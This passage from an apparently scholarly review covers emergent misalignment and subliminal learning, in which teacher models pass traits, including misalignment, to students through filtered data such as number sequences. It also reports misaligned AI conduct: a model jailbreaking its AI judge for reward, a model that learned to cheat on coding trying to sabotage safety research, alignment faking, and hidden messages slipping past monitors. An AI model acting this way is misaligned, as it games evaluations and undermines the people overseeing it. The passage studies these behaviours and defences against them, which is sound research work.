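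All of these experiments measured harmful answers. A broad but harmless change caused by training on harmless data would be better evidence that the effect is general. Betley, Cocola and colleagues report such a case in *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors*. They trained a model to use outdated names for birds, and it began to answer unrelated questions as if it were the nineteenth century. This can happen without any failure of safety training. The model seems to have learned what kind of writer would use such names, which is close to the explanation OpenAI proposes for the effects of training on bad advice.

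### Experiments that would separate the explanations

The matched controls in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* show that resemblance to the training prompts can't fully explain the misalignment. A model trained on good answers to the same prompts doesn't become misaligned, even though the distances between the training prompts and the test questions are identical. Distance can help predict where a change will appear, but the training answers determine whether that change is harmful.

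The other two explanations are compatible, because an existing persona could be why the broad solution is easier to learn. To test this, researchers could block the persona directions during fine-tuning while still letting the model learn to give bad medical advice. If its other answers stayed aligned, the persona would be the cause of the spread. If they became misaligned anyway, the broad solution must be easy to learn for another reason. Nadaf's experiment came close to this test, but the blocked model failed to learn the bad medical advice.

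Nadaf also compared bad data from one domain with the same amount spread over four. If bad answers serve as evidence about the speaker during training, the varied data should have a stronger effect, because it is harder to explain as ignorance of one subject. The results leave this prediction unsettled. The varied data raised the log-probability of misaligned answers by 12.6 more than a combination of four separately trained models, but the sign reversed on a measure that also included aligned answers, and the judge's scores showed no reliable difference between four domains and one.

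### Affiliations and reasons

Unlike most researchers who took up the reversal curse, those who study emergent misalignment usually give a safety reason, even when their methods come from general research on fine-tuning:

| Work | Affiliation | Venue | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | OpenAI | Preprint, 2025 | Predicting and preventing harmful generalisation |
| Soligo and colleagues | Includes Neel Nanda, who works on interpretability | ICLR 2026 | Understanding what training favours; monitoring misalignment |
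| Zhang and colleagues | Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, Meta | ICML 2026 workshop | Explaining fine-tuning; misuse by bad actors |
| Li and colleagues | University of Chicago | Preprint, 2026 | AI safety and understanding of language models |
| Nadaf | Independent | Preprint, 2026 | Explaining the spread; finding defences |
| Costa and Vicente | Universities of São Paulo and Chicago | Preprint, 2026 | Fragility of safety training |
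| *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* | ETH Zürich | Preprint, 2026 | Comparable measurements |
| *An Emergent Mirage* | University of Maryland, Carnegie Mellon | Preprint, 2026 | Robustness when training data are imperfect |
| Villegas-Suarez and colleagues | LASR Labs, Warsaw University of Technology | Preprint, 2026 | Risks of routine model updates |

The finding itself encourages this, since anyone who measures harmful answers has reason to want fewer of them. Funding also overlaps, as Coefficient Giving supported the work by Zhang and colleagues. But Li and colleagues want researchers to spend less effort on evil personas and more on how training data shape generalisation. Their distance measure would apply equally well to a harmless change, such as a model learning to write like a nineteenth-century naturalist.

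## Subliminal learning and its study as a distillation effect, July 2025 to 2026

Betley and colleagues had already passed misalignment from one copy of GPT-4o to another through number sequences, but numbers such as 666 were a clue to where the data came from. *Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2025) removed such numbers and found that misalignment still passed from one model to the other. A liking for owls passed in the same way.

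The team, which included Betley, Anna Sztyber-Betley and Owain Evans, did the work through Anthropic's fellowship programme. They published it in July 2025, and *Nature* published a version in April 2026.

### Owls in number sequences

The main experiment is a form of distillation with a filter:

1. The researchers give a model a system prompt, which is an instruction placed before the conversation, telling it to love owls. This model is the teacher.
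2. The teacher continues lists of numbers, writing text such as "285, 574, 384".
3. The researchers discard every reply that doesn't fit a strict numerical format.
4. They fine-tune the original model, without the owl prompt, on the remaining replies. They then ask this student questions such as what its favourite animal is.

According to Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026), a press release about the journal version, students based on GPT-4.1 named the teacher's favourite animal or tree more than 60% of the time. Students whose teacher had no favourite named that animal or tree 12% of the time, so training on model-written numbers doesn't have this effect by itself.

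Traits also passed through code and through written reasoning about maths problems. In the reasoning experiment, the teacher had become misaligned after training on insecure code. The team trained the student only on reasoning that reached the right answer and contained nothing misaligned. The student still became misaligned, while students of aligned teachers did not.

The filter may have missed traces of the traits. The team looked for them by reading many examples and by asking language models to classify the data, but neither method reliably found any. A better detector might, so a comparison between models is stronger evidence. Numbers written by a teacher based on GPT-4.1 nano passed on the trait to another copy of GPT-4.1 nano but not to Qwen2.5, which should have been able to pick up any ordinary meaning in them. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o could pass traits to each other, probably because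 OpenAI had trained both from the same earlier model.

A post on the linguistics blog Language Log, *Like learning physics by watching Einstein do yoga* (2025), called this the most interesting recent research on language models that its author had seen, but described the word "subliminal" as somewhat misleading. In psychology, a subliminal stimulus is one that people could interpret normally if it were above the threshold of conscious perception. The objection is fair, because people can't find a liking for owls in these numbers even when they study them.

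### Why imitation moves a student towards its teacher

Cloud and colleagues also proved that one small step of imitation moves a student towards its teacher, whatever the training data are about. The core of the argument is short. Let θ₀ be the weights that both models start from, and suppose that learning the trait moved the teacher to θ₀ + d. Let f(θ) be the model's outputs on some unrelated input, and let J be the matrix of slopes that gives the change in each output for a small change in each weight. If d is small, the teacher's outputs differ from the student's by about

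f(θ₀ + d) − f(θ₀) ≈ J d

The student trains to reduce half the squared difference between these outputs. One step of gradient descent with learning rate η changes its weights by

s = η Jᵀ J d

The inner product of this step with the teacher's movement is

d · s = η dᵀ Jᵀ J d = η ‖J d‖²

A squared length is never negative, so the step never points away from the teacher. The inner product is zero only if the teacher's movement does not change the outputs that the student copies.

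An invented model has two weights and one output. Training the teacher to favour owls changed its weights by d = (0.3, −0.1), and the output on a number prompt has slopes J = (1, 2) with respect to the weights. The teacher's output is therefore higher than the student's by 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.1. With a learning rate of 0.5, the student's step is 0.5 × 0.1 × (1, 2) = (0.05, 0.1). The student's second weight moves in the opposite direction to the teacher's, but the first weight contributes more to the inner product of the student's step and d, which is positive at 0.015 − 0.01 = 0.005.

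A student can move towards the teacher without acquiring the trait. Suppose the slopes of the model's liking for owls are (3, −1), which point in the same direction as d, as they would if the teacher had learned the trait in one small step. The teacher's liking then rises by 1.0 and the student's by 0.05. After many training steps, d may no longer point in the same direction as the slopes. If the slopes were (1, −1), the teacher's liking would rise by 0.4, but the student's would fall by 0.05.

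The argument therefore assumes that the teacher and student start from the same weights, that the teacher's weights change only slightly, and that the student takes a single small step. If the student starts from different weights, the gap between the outputs mostly reflects the different starting points instead of the trait. This is consistent with the failure to pass traits from GPT-4.1 nano to Qwen2.5. But the theorem doesn't directly cover the owl experiment, because the owl prompt leaves the teacher's weights unchanged, so d is zero. It applies more naturally to the teachers that Cloud and colleagues fine-tuned to have a trait.

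### A digit classifier trained on noise

Cloud and colleagues tested the idea on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Their small network had ten outputs for the digits and a few extra outputs with no assigned meaning. They trained the teacher to classify digits using only the ten digit outputs. They then trained a student with the same starting weights to copy the teacher's extra outputs on images that contained no digits. Afterwards the student could classify digits, although its training had included no digits or labels. This is possible because the same hidden layers feed all the outputs, so training the teacher on digits also changed its extra outputs.

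Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, repeated this test 100 times with three extra outputs and images of random noise. The students classified 55.28% of digits correctly on average, compared with about 10% for guessing. Individual students ranged from 26% to 76%.

They also checked whether the theorem's mechanism continues after the first step. At each step they compared the gradient for copying the extra outputs with the gradient for classifying digits. The two gradients pointed in slightly similar directions on 78% of steps, but their average cosine similarity was only 0.0075, where 1 means the same direction.

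To test whether such a small overlap mattered, the researchers removed it from the copying gradient. For example, if the copying gradient is (0.1, 2) and the digit gradient is (1, 0), the student uses (0, 2) instead. Students trained this way copied the extra outputs just as well, but their accuracy on digits fell to 10.14%. This is convincing evidence that a small overlap, repeated over many steps, produces the effect in this network.

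Li, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, studied the same setting and derived how the first imitation step changes the digit outputs z themselves:

change in z ≈ η × η′ × M Mᵀ × (−∇L)

Here η and η′ are the student's and teacher's learning rates, and −∇L is the change in the digit outputs that would most reduce the error on a real digit. M describes how changing the hidden layers affects both the digit outputs on a real image and the extra outputs on a noise image. Multiplying by M Mᵀ can weaken the helpful change but cannot reverse it. M has no more independent directions than there are extra outputs, which explains why students learn more when they have more outputs to copy. The team argues that noise teaches better than real images because it excites every part of the network. The formula holds for a single step on a single digit, and the team acknowledges that longer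 training breaks its symmetry.

In *Quantum Subliminal Learning*, the physicists Zhang and Chen (2026) found that as they moved the teacher further, its students first improved and then got worse. A small movement leaves the students little to copy, while a large one takes the teacher beyond the region where the linear approximation works.

Zhang and Chen also tested outputs with an ordinary purpose. They trained networks on pictures of both digits and clothing, then taught the teacher to confuse trousers with sandals. The student copied only the teacher's digit outputs on pictures of digits. A narrow classical network picked up 41% of the teacher's confusion, and a simulated quantum network picked up 95%. Convolutional networks, the usual kind for images, picked up almost none. In the convolutional networks, the weight changes behind the confusion barely affected the digit outputs, the case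 where J d is close to zero. A student that shares the teacher's starting point therefore picks up a change only if that change also affects the outputs the student copies.

### What earlier distillation research had found

Researchers already knew that a student model could learn things from a teacher's outputs that its training examples didn't show. In 2015, Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean trained a student on a teacher's outputs for images of every digit except 3, and the student learned to recognise 3s. This was possible because a teacher's outputs include a probability for every digit. If the teacher gives an untidy 2 a 9% chance of being a 3, the student learns something about the shape of a 3. Cloud and colleagues mention this experiment as a precedent. Their own test goes further by training the student without any images of digits or any of the teacher's digit outputs.

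Behrens and Zdeborová (2025) reported a more closely related result in *Dataset Distillation for Memorized Data* in June, a month before Cloud and colleagues reported theirs. They trained teachers to memorise random data, which contain no pattern from which a student could infer a missing label. They then trained students on the teacher's full probabilities for some of the data. The students did better than chance on the data they had not seen, and in some cases got everything right. The result depended strongly on the temperature, a setting that controls how evenly the probabilities are spread. With enough of these probabilities, students could reconstruct the teacher's answers to every possible input.

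That explanation concerns what the teacher's outputs determine, and doesn't require the student to start from the teacher's weights. The owl experiment also gives the student far less information, since the student sees only the numbers the teacher wrote, not the probability it gave each alternative. So the earlier work made it less surprising that students learn about cases they haven't seen, but didn't predict that a list of numbers could change a model's favourite animal.

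*Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (Hu, Koyejo and Potts, 2026) connects the owl experiment with context distillation, which others had described by 2021. In context distillation, developers train a model to behave without a prompt as it does with one. The owl experiment does this using questions unrelated to the prompt.

Hu and colleagues show that, in theory, the numbers identify the prompt that produced them. Let s* be the teacher's prompt and s any other prompt. If the original model has prompt s, its average loss on the teacher's replies is

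loss(s) = constant + KL(replies under s* ‖ replies under s)

The Kullback–Leibler divergence is never negative and is zero when the two prompts are the same, so no prompt can do better than the teacher's own. In practice, the dataset is finite and filtered, and nobody can search every possible prompt. The team therefore trained a set of numbers to act as a prompt, had the model put them into words, and kept the wording that best predicted the data. Their method named the right animal in 18 of 20 attempts. Someone with access to the model can therefore recover the trait from the data, which answers part of the original puzzle about detection.

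### How a list of numbers could carry a preference

In 2025, Amir Zur and others proposed an explanation they call token entanglement, in which raising the probability of a number can also raise the probability of an unrelated word. Suppose, as an invented example, that "417" and "owl" are entangled. A teacher model with a preference for owls would write "417" slightly more often, and a student model that learned to write "417" would also become more likely to say "owl".

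Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, give two reasons to doubt this. First, Simon Schrodi and others had found that traits still passed to students trained only on tokens that were not entangled. Second, a student that has acquired a preference for cats never answers "cat" when asked for its least favourite animal. If training simply made the word more probable, it should affect answers about both favourite and least favourite animals.

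Schrodi's group traced the signal instead to divergence tokens, the few tokens where teachers with different preferences would write different things. A teacher that prefers owls and one that prefers cats might write the same first nine numbers in a list and differ on the tenth. Blank and colleagues agree that this helps locate the signal, but object that it doesn't explain how the student turns it into a preference.

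Their own explanation uses steering vectors, which other researchers had already used to explain how a model infers that a code name stands for Tokyo. They define two vectors for a trait such as loving cats:

- The teacher vector is the average change in the original model's activations when a neutral system prompt is replaced by one about loving cats.
- The student vector is the average change in activations after fine-tuning, with a neutral prompt both times.

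The two vectors became closely aligned as the student trained. The team had the teacher write its numbers with the cat prompt in place but the teacher vector removed, and almost none of the preference passed to the student. When they added the vector without any prompt, the preference passed. In the trained student, undoing the change along the student vector removed more than half of the preference.

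This suggests how meaningless data can carry a trait. The vector that makes a model favour cats also slightly changes which numbers it writes, in ways that depend on the details of that model. The student can predict those numbers better by learning the same vector, which then makes it favour cats when someone asks about animals. The explanation also helps with the gap in the theorem, because adding a fixed vector to a layer is much like changing some of its weights, so a teacher with a prompt can behave as though its weights had changed.

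Blank and colleagues used the idea to predict which of 16 animal preferences would pass to a student. Preferences for raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs did not pass, and in those four cases adding the teacher vector to the original Qwen model hadn't produced the preference either. Students also learned random vectors, but with no visible effect on their preferences. The team acknowledges that a single vector doesn't account for the whole effect, and that their explanation of how training installs the vector is only preliminary.

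Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift*, looked at how the change builds up. They score each of the teacher's replies by its preference gap:

gap = log P(reply | owl prompt) − average of log P(reply | neutral prompt)

If a list of numbers has a probability of three in a million with the owl prompt and two in a million without it, the gap is log 1.5, or about 0.41. The gap can be negative for an individual reply, but its average over the teacher's own replies is always at least zero because that average is another Kullback–Leibler divergence.

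The gap hardly predicted the effect of training on a single reply, with correlations between 0.05 and 0.27 at the start of training. When the team sorted the replies into ten groups by gap and trained a student on each group for 200 steps, the correlation rose to between 0.77 and 0.85. Averaging within groups accounts for some of this increase, since it removes variation between replies. But the result resembles what Kitkana and Arora found in the digit network, where a weak effect also accumulated over many steps.

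Liu and colleagues also prove a theorem about this drift, but it shows only that a student moves toward the trait if the accumulated signal outweighs everything else that moves it. The experiments are more informative, and they support an account that fits well with the one based on steering vectors, since both describe a student moving in the same direction that the prompt shifted its teacher.

### Related traits move together

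Most of these studies ask whether the student picked up its teacher's exact trait. Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, measured 30 traits at once, such as preferences for 30 colours. They trained a student for each trait and recorded how much more likely every possible answer became:

transfer from z to z′ = average of log(probability of z′ after training / probability before)

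Suppose that training on numbers from a teacher model that prefers emerald raises the probability of "green" from 10% to 20% and of "emerald" from 0.1% to 0.15%. The transfer, measured as the increase in natural log probability, is 0.69 to green and 0.41 to emerald. Zhao and Zhong found the same pattern in real models. Across 30 combinations of model, type of trait and type of data, another answer gained more than the teacher's own trait in 75.3% of cases.

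The signal is still somewhat specific. The teacher's own trait came first in the remaining 24.7% of cases, compared with 3.3% expected from a random ranking of 30 answers. In every combination, traits in the same group as the teacher's, such as similar colours, also gained more than traits in other groups. Students moved towards the whole group early in training, and differences within the group appeared later. An auditor who tested only for a preference for emerald could therefore miss a student that had come to prefer green.

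Zhao and Zhong also used the full matrix to compare explanations. In twelve settings with Qwen2.5, they tested how well different measures predicted which traits would increase. A measure based on adding the teacher's vector to the original model had correlations of 0.35 to 0.81 with the results, while two measures based on token entanglement had correlations of −0.13 to 0.44. These results favour the steering-vector explanation, although the entanglement measures covered only the first number or other item after each prompt and so would miss any signal in the order of a sequence.

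### When the effect fails

Subliminal learning is much less reliable in open models than the original figures for GPT-4.1 suggest. Yanagisawa, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models*, measured how training changed the probability that a model would begin its answer with the teacher's favourite animal. These are the average changes in percentage points:

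| Model | Number sequences | Maths reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | −0.2 | +1.1 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | +3.4 | +1.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | +9.1 | +0.3 |
| Llama 3 8B | +0.8 | +0.9 |
| Gemma 3 4B | +2.2 | +13.3 |

Qwen2.5 7B learned the preference from numbers but hardly at all from reasoning, while Gemma did the opposite. Preferences also rose and then disappeared during training, so the result can depend on when researchers stop training. Repeated runs also gave different results. In the experiments by Liu and colleagues, Qwen students of a teacher model that preferred owls chose owls 30.7% of the time, with a standard deviation of 15.7 points.

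How strongly a trait passes from teacher to student also depends on the type of data. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) describes eight new kinds of task, and traits passed in all of them. With lists of names, preferences for all nine animals passed strongly. With summaries, a preference for whales passed almost every time, while one for giraffes did not pass at all.

The method of fine-tuning may matter more than any of these. Blank and colleagues found no subliminal learning in three open models when they adjusted all the weights instead of training LoRA's small correction. The effect also didn't appear with plain gradient descent. It required an optimiser such as Adam, which scales the step for each weight separately and so stops a few very large gradients from obscuring the weak signal. They note that another group got the effect with plain gradient descent after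 tuning the settings, but they couldn't reproduce this.

*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) takes the stronger position in its title, which seems too broad. The digit networks learned without LoRA, and Hu and colleagues produced the effect in language models by training only the token embeddings, including in some models that had shown no sign of it with the usual method. Still, restricting what training can change seems to help produce the effect in language models. Because OpenAI keeps its fine-tuning method private, outsiders cannot tell whether the results for GPT-4.1 depended on such a restriction.

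Hu and colleagues also recovered the teacher's trait from datasets that had failed to change a student. The numbers in those datasets contained a signal of the trait even though training did not pass the trait to the student, so a failed replication doesn't show that a dataset is free of that signal.

### Crossing between models and into images

Liu and colleagues gave transfer between model families a favourable test. Each student ranked 40,000 number sequences from a teacher by their preference gap and trained on the top 10,000. These are the percentages of answers that named owls:

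| Teacher | Qwen student | Llama student | Gemma student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 10.4 | 1.0 | 2.1 |
| Llama | 1.0 | 6.8 | 1.5 |
| Gemma | 2.1 | 0.8 | 29.3 |

Before training, Qwen and Llama named owls about 1% of the time, so little or no preference for owls passed to them from models in other families. The students learned to predict the other models' numbers almost perfectly, which rules out a failure to learn the data as the explanation.

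Ordinary text can transfer a preference between model families, which lists of numbers cannot do. In *Subliminal Learning Across Models*, a LessWrong post, researchers had Gemma 3 12B answer open-ended questions with a hidden preference for Catholicism, the United Kingdom, New York City, Stalin or Ronald Reagan. They removed anything that mentioned the subject, even indirectly. Qwen, OLMo and a smaller Gemma model still acquired the preference after training on the answers. The preference probably spread by a different route than in the owl experiment. Open-ended answers can express attitudes associated with a subject without naming it, and any competent model can learn from those. Lists of numbers contain nothing comparable for a model from another family to learn from.

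A trait can also pass from text to pictures. In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026) took models that handle both text and images, trained them on number sequences, and used them to interpret prompts for an image generator. The generator drew the teacher's favourite animal more often, but preferences for a colour or a style did not carry over. The MIT team also developed a way to identify the trait from a student's weights, which worked for nearly every student, including those whose trait did not show in the images.

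### Keeping the trait out

Since filtering the data doesn't reliably work, researchers have tried to change how the student trains. Yanagisawa and colleagues propose liminal training, which adds a penalty for moving away from the original model's probabilities. The penalty stays at full strength at first, then falls to zero. This cut the average gain in students' preference for the teacher's animal from 3.0 to 0.2 percentage points with number sequences and from 3.3 to 0.9 with maths reasoning. Students still improved at maths by 22.2 points on average, compared with 23.0 without the penalty, though Llama improved by 7.3 points less.

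Developers can use liminal training without knowing which trait to look for, but it may only delay the trait's transfer. When Kitkana and Arora tried it on digit classifiers, the students' accuracy fell only from 55.28% to 48.97%, because they caught up as the penalty weakened. Digit classifiers are very different from language models, but the result is a reason to test the method on language models with longer training.

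The method of Liu and colleagues targets one trait. They use a fixed set of questions to estimate how far the student has drifted towards the trait, and set a lower and an upper limit:

penalty = λ × [max(0, drift − upper limit)² + max(0, lower limit − drift)²]

The student trains normally while its drift stays between the limits. If the upper limit is 0.1 and the drift reaches 0.4, the penalty is 0.09λ. In Qwen, the method reduced malicious responses from 29.55% to 6.45% and owl preferences from 30.7% to 1.7%, with almost no loss of accuracy on the number task. An ordinary penalty on all changes reduced malicious responses as much but lowered accuracy by about 12 points. In Llama, the new method lowered accuracy by about 4 points in the animal experiments.

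The method's main weakness is that developers must know the trait in advance, and not knowing it is usually why a filter fails. The team also acknowledges that a student model might acquire the trait in a way that the team's questions don't measure.

### Safety reasons and distillation reasons

Cloud and colleagues were concerned about how developers already use one model to write training data for another and filter out anything undesirable. A model that cheats to get a high reward could write reasoning that looks sound and still pass on its tendency to cheat. They worried most about models that only pretend to be aligned, because such a model might behave well in every test and still affect the models trained on its output. Someone who controlled a model's training data could also exploit the effect.

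This concern explains the experiment's design. A researcher who only wanted to know what distillation transfers would have had less reason to filter the data so strictly or to include a misaligned teacher. But the findings can be described without mentioning the concern, since the main result can be stated as a percentage of answers that name owls, and the theorem covers any change in a teacher, good or bad.

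Several later groups are also motivated by safety. Liu and colleagues treat the transmission of misalignment as a direct safety concern and designed their defence in response. Kitkana and Arora worry that misalignment could pass from one generation of models to the next, and received a grant from BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety. Yanagisawa and colleagues want to prevent unwanted traits in general, from stylistic habits to unsafe behaviour. Hu and colleagues want developers to be able to detect a dataset's hidden effects before training on it.

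Blank and colleagues had support from MATS, and Neel Nanda is a co-author. Yet they present their work as solving the puzzle of how meaningless data can carry meaning. Zhao and Zhong mention safety and transparency in their opening paragraph, then study the effect as a statistical pattern.

Li, Ying and colleagues, at the Rochester Institute of Technology and Google, go furthest in treating subliminal learning as a property of distillation. They introduce it as a challenge to the usual assumption that a student model learns only from outputs relevant to its task, and don't mention AI risk. Before the term existed, Behrens and Zdeborová had asked what passes from teacher to student, which they describe as a question about memorisation.

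## The argument over whether this is safety research

Many of the groups that explained, repaired or reused these findings did not cite AI risk as a reason for their work. Owain Evans, who supervised several of the original projects, describes his work as an attempt to understand abilities that could make a misaligned model dangerous. Sceptics consider the findings ordinary results about generalisation, and some safety-minded readers worry that publishing them helps developers build more capable models.

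### What a model could work out unobserved

Evans set out his reasons in a talk in December 2023, three months after the reversal curse paper. If models become very good at drawing conclusions from their training data without writing out any steps, he said, they could form plans that nobody can read, including plans to manipulate people. They could also work out facts that developers had deliberately removed, such as how to build a weapon or how the developers will test the model.

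If models are bad at this and don't improve with size, developers could keep dangerous facts from a model by removing them from its training data. The model would also have to write out its reasoning to reach a new conclusion, so a monitor could stop it as soon as it began to plan something harmful.

On this argument, even a negative result matters for safety. One of Evans's main examples was the reversal curse, in which models fail to draw a simple conclusion. Someone who fears hidden reasoning should find this failure mildly reassuring and want to know whether it will last. It also follows that a fix such as reverse training could remove a limit on what models can work out unobserved.

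Evans also described a preliminary experiment on cheating. His group fine-tuned a Llama model on statements saying that a language model acting as a judge gives high scores to a certain kind of jailbreak, or text that tricks the judge. The team then asked the model for a film review and told it to aim for a high score. The fine-tuned model tried the jailbreak 4% of the time, while a model without this training never did. Each successful jailbreak earned a score of 1,000, so reinforcement learning soon made it the model's usual answer. When the team told the model that a human would judge the review, it never tried the jailbreak.

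This is closer to the original fear than the Pangolin experiment was, because the model used a fact about the judge, and only where it applied. But the prompt explained the set-up and asked for a high score, and Evans said the behaviour didn't generalise very far.

By 2026 Evans was talking more about unintended changes in behaviour. Zershaaneh Qureshi interviewed him for 80,000 Hours, in an episode that Qureshi (2026) dates to 30 June and 1 July. Qureshi had first thought emergent misalignment showed how a malicious person could tamper with training data, so that protection against tampering would solve the problem. Evans replied by describing a follow-up study in which Anthropic researchers trained a Claude model on coding tasks, some of which it could pass by cheating. The model learned to cheat and also began to behave badly in ways unrelated to coding. When the researchers had it help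 with safety research in a real codebase, it tried to sabotage the work.

Two of his own group's experiments suggest that checking the data or the finished model may not be enough. In one, the group fine-tuned a model on about 90 harmless facts that fit Hitler, such as his taste in music. No single fact identified him, so a filter that examined them one at a time would have had nothing to remove. The model nevertheless gave its name as Adolf Hitler and expressed his political views. In the other, the group trained a model on recipes, and only those with fish or seafood included a harmful ingredient. The model gave sensible advice when asked how to make money quickly, but suggested something like stealing cargo when the question was about the maritime industry. A safety test with no questions about the sea would probably have missed this.

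These examples are good evidence that developers need to know how models generalise, but weaker evidence that such failures will be common. Evans concedes that the Hitler dataset was contrived and that it is unclear whether anything similar would happen by accident. The Anthropic study is more persuasive because it used something close to the company's normal training.

### The case for calling it ordinary science

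The opposing case is more scattered. Its clearest statement is in *Nature*'s peer review file for the emergent misalignment paper *Training LLMs on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*. The two anonymous referees who wrote the sceptical report described the subject as "an unexpected generalisation effect" and asked for the analysis such an effect would normally receive. They wanted to know whether pretraining data or influence functions could explain it, and whether researchers who try to make models forget things had seen something similar. Even the favourable referee called it one of very many possible results about which training data lead to which behaviour.

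The sceptical referees also argued that a real dataset would probably contain only a small share of unsafe examples. In their reply, Betley and colleagues cited an OpenAI finding that supports this objection. The model became misaligned only once bad examples made up 75% of an insecure-code dataset, or 25% of a medical one. Betley and colleagues pointed to other routes to misalignment, including deliberate poisoning, malicious fine-tuning by customers, and training data written by a compromised model.

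The referees' report is less convincing as an argument about whether the work is safety research. The referees thought that much of the effect could come from goal misgeneralisation, in which a model learns an aim that fits its training data but differs from the one its developers intended. But goal misgeneralisation is itself a subject of alignment research, so a result that follows from it could be unoriginal and still be safety research.

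*Safetywashing* (2024) objects more broadly to loose use of the label. Its meta-analysis of dozens of models finds that many AI safety benchmarks correlate highly with measures of general capability. If a safety test ranks models in nearly the same order as a general exam, a better score may only mean a more capable model. "Safetywashing" is the practice of presenting such gains as progress on safety. The paper proposes defining safety research by goals that are empirically separable from general progress in capability.

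This standard gives odd results for the findings here. Accuracy on reversed questions stayed near zero at every size of GPT-3, so it was separable from general capability, but few people would call answering such questions a safety goal. Emergent misalignment fits the standard better. It was stronger in some of the more capable models, so greater capability alone is unlikely to remove it. Out-of-context reasoning does not fit easily, because safety researchers want to measure it and may prefer models to score low on it. The charge of safetywashing is also hard to apply to the reversal curse paper, whose main text contains no claim of progress on safety.

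Some academics object to the vocabulary more than to the experiments. In an interview published as *Owain Evans on Situational Awareness and Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Evans said that academics are on average more sceptical than people at AI companies and safety institutes about applying terms such as "situational awareness", or even "knowledge", to language models. He still thought that academia had produced more of the work on out-of-context reasoning in total, though companies may not publish all of theirs.

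The same result can also interest people for different reasons. In the comments on Cloud and colleagues' forum announcement of subliminal learning, one reader feared that the effect would let a misaligned model send messages past its overseer. Another said it made them curious about language models "irrespective of their importance to any existential risks". A third noted that the effect doesn't occur when the numbers are only in the prompt, which is good news for monitoring.

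Whether work is called safety research can depend little on the fault being studied. In a case Evans described to 80,000 Hours, Google DeepMind's alignment team studied the tendency of Gemini models to insist that it could not really be 2026, a fault any company would want to fix. The team found that the tendency could pass from one Gemini model to another even after filtering. Evans thinks the cause differs from the one in the owl experiment, because the two models had been trained separately.

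### Whether publication helps capabilities

Mikita Balesni and Evans both contributed to the information hazard review of the reversal curse paper. Evans later explained, in answer to a question from his co-author Max Kaufmann, that the team had asked someone at a top AI lab how much publication would speed up progress. They wanted an outside opinion to reduce their own bias.

The review is good evidence that the team was thinking about AI risk, since researchers interested only in generalisation would have had little reason to hold one. It also supports part of the objection, because there would have been much less to review if the result could be useful only for safety. Berglund and colleagues record in their list of contributions that the review took place, but not what it concluded.

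Evans accepts that any research explaining how models work, including interpretability, could also make them more capable. But he argues that developers can make progress without such explanations, by training larger models or by trying many small changes and keeping whatever works. He also argues that results kept private are unlikely to help safety. He guessed that work of this kind had so far affected the most advanced models relatively little, and considered publication a reasonable trade-off.

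The modest benchmark gains from reverse training are consistent with his guess, though they don't show what companies have done privately. The trade-off is harder to defend for the reversal curse than for his later work. Published work that uses the reversal curse mostly tries to fix it or compares model designs, and any improvement from this would be in capability. Nobody has shown a comparable benefit for safety, beyond what the result shows about the limits of hidden reasoning. By contrast, much of the follow-up work on emergent misalignment tries to detect or prevent harmful behaviour.

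### What citation counts can show

The February 2025 preprint by Betley and colleagues had 72 citations on Google Scholar a little over seven months after it appeared. They offered this as a sign that the broader research community found the work relevant and impactful.

The 72 citations show that people noticed the paper quickly, but not why. About 43 of them would be mere mentions if the share was the same as *Citing Less Critically* found at NLP conferences. Only some of the citing papers had been peer reviewed, and the total doesn't separate safety researchers from everyone else.

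Citation counts also depend on what a paper offers. Evans thought *TruthfulQA* had received the most follow-up of his papers, with other researchers using it. Anyone who evaluates a model with a test may cite it, whereas a strange result attracts people who want to explain it. A higher count for one of the founding papers would therefore be poor evidence that its finding or its safety motive mattered more.

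### What the money and the programmes explain

The reversal curse paper's acknowledgements tie it more closely to safety research than its affiliations do. Four of its seven authors listed universities, one was independent, and the other two were at Apollo Research and the UK AI Safety Institute. The team thanks the Center for AI Safety, Open Philanthropy and SERI MATS, and also thanks Roger Grosse, David Krueger and Dmitrii Krasheninnikov for comments. Grosse had led the influence-function study, and Krueger and Krasheninnikov had worked on which sources a model treats as reliable. The three safety projects that found the reversal effect "in some form" were therefore in contact by the time the paper appeared, which makes their findings less impressive as separate discoveries.

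Many of the researchers came to this work through fellowships, which gave newer researchers time and a supervisor. Evans said that most of his projects over the previous couple of years had involved people from MATS, and later papers similarly involved fellows at Constellation and Anthropic.

They may also have influenced the choice of question. Evans looks for ideas that people discuss on forums such as LessWrong but have not defined, and tries to make them measurable. He credits this approach partly to his background in analytic philosophy and cognitive science. A student in a group that studied only factual recall would have been less likely to come across a question about situational awareness.

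Money probably explains less, since the main reversal experiments were cheap. Evans thinks people overestimate how much computing power good safety research needs, and he recommends OpenAI's cheap fine-tuning service, which is open to anyone. Wang and Sun's work on the reversal curse also shows that a safety funder's support doesn't determine how researchers present their results.

Funding records can't show whether the same researchers, with the same time and tools but no worry about AI risk, would have made the same discoveries. The closest comparison is with a second group that found the same result while working for other reasons.

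### The inference from independent discovery

Allen-Zhu and Li published the reversal curse four days after Berglund and colleagues did, and gave no safety reason for their work. A safety motive therefore seems to have been unnecessary for finding it.

A rough calculation shows how strong this evidence is. Suppose that groups without a safety motive would have published the result at some random time after Berglund and colleagues, with an average wait of T days. The chance of one doing so within four days is

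1 − e^(−4/T)

The probability of this is about 0.4% if the average wait is three years, and about 12%, or 34 times as high, if it is a month. The model is crude, because research takes months and people notice coincidences more than near misses. Still, the result seems unlikely to have stayed undiscovered for years without the safety team.

Allen-Zhu and Li discovered the reversal curse without stating a safety motive, though they may have had safety concerns that they left out of their paper. Their discovery doesn't show that Berglund's team would have found it without such a motive, since the team came across it during a project that existed because they were concerned about situational awareness.

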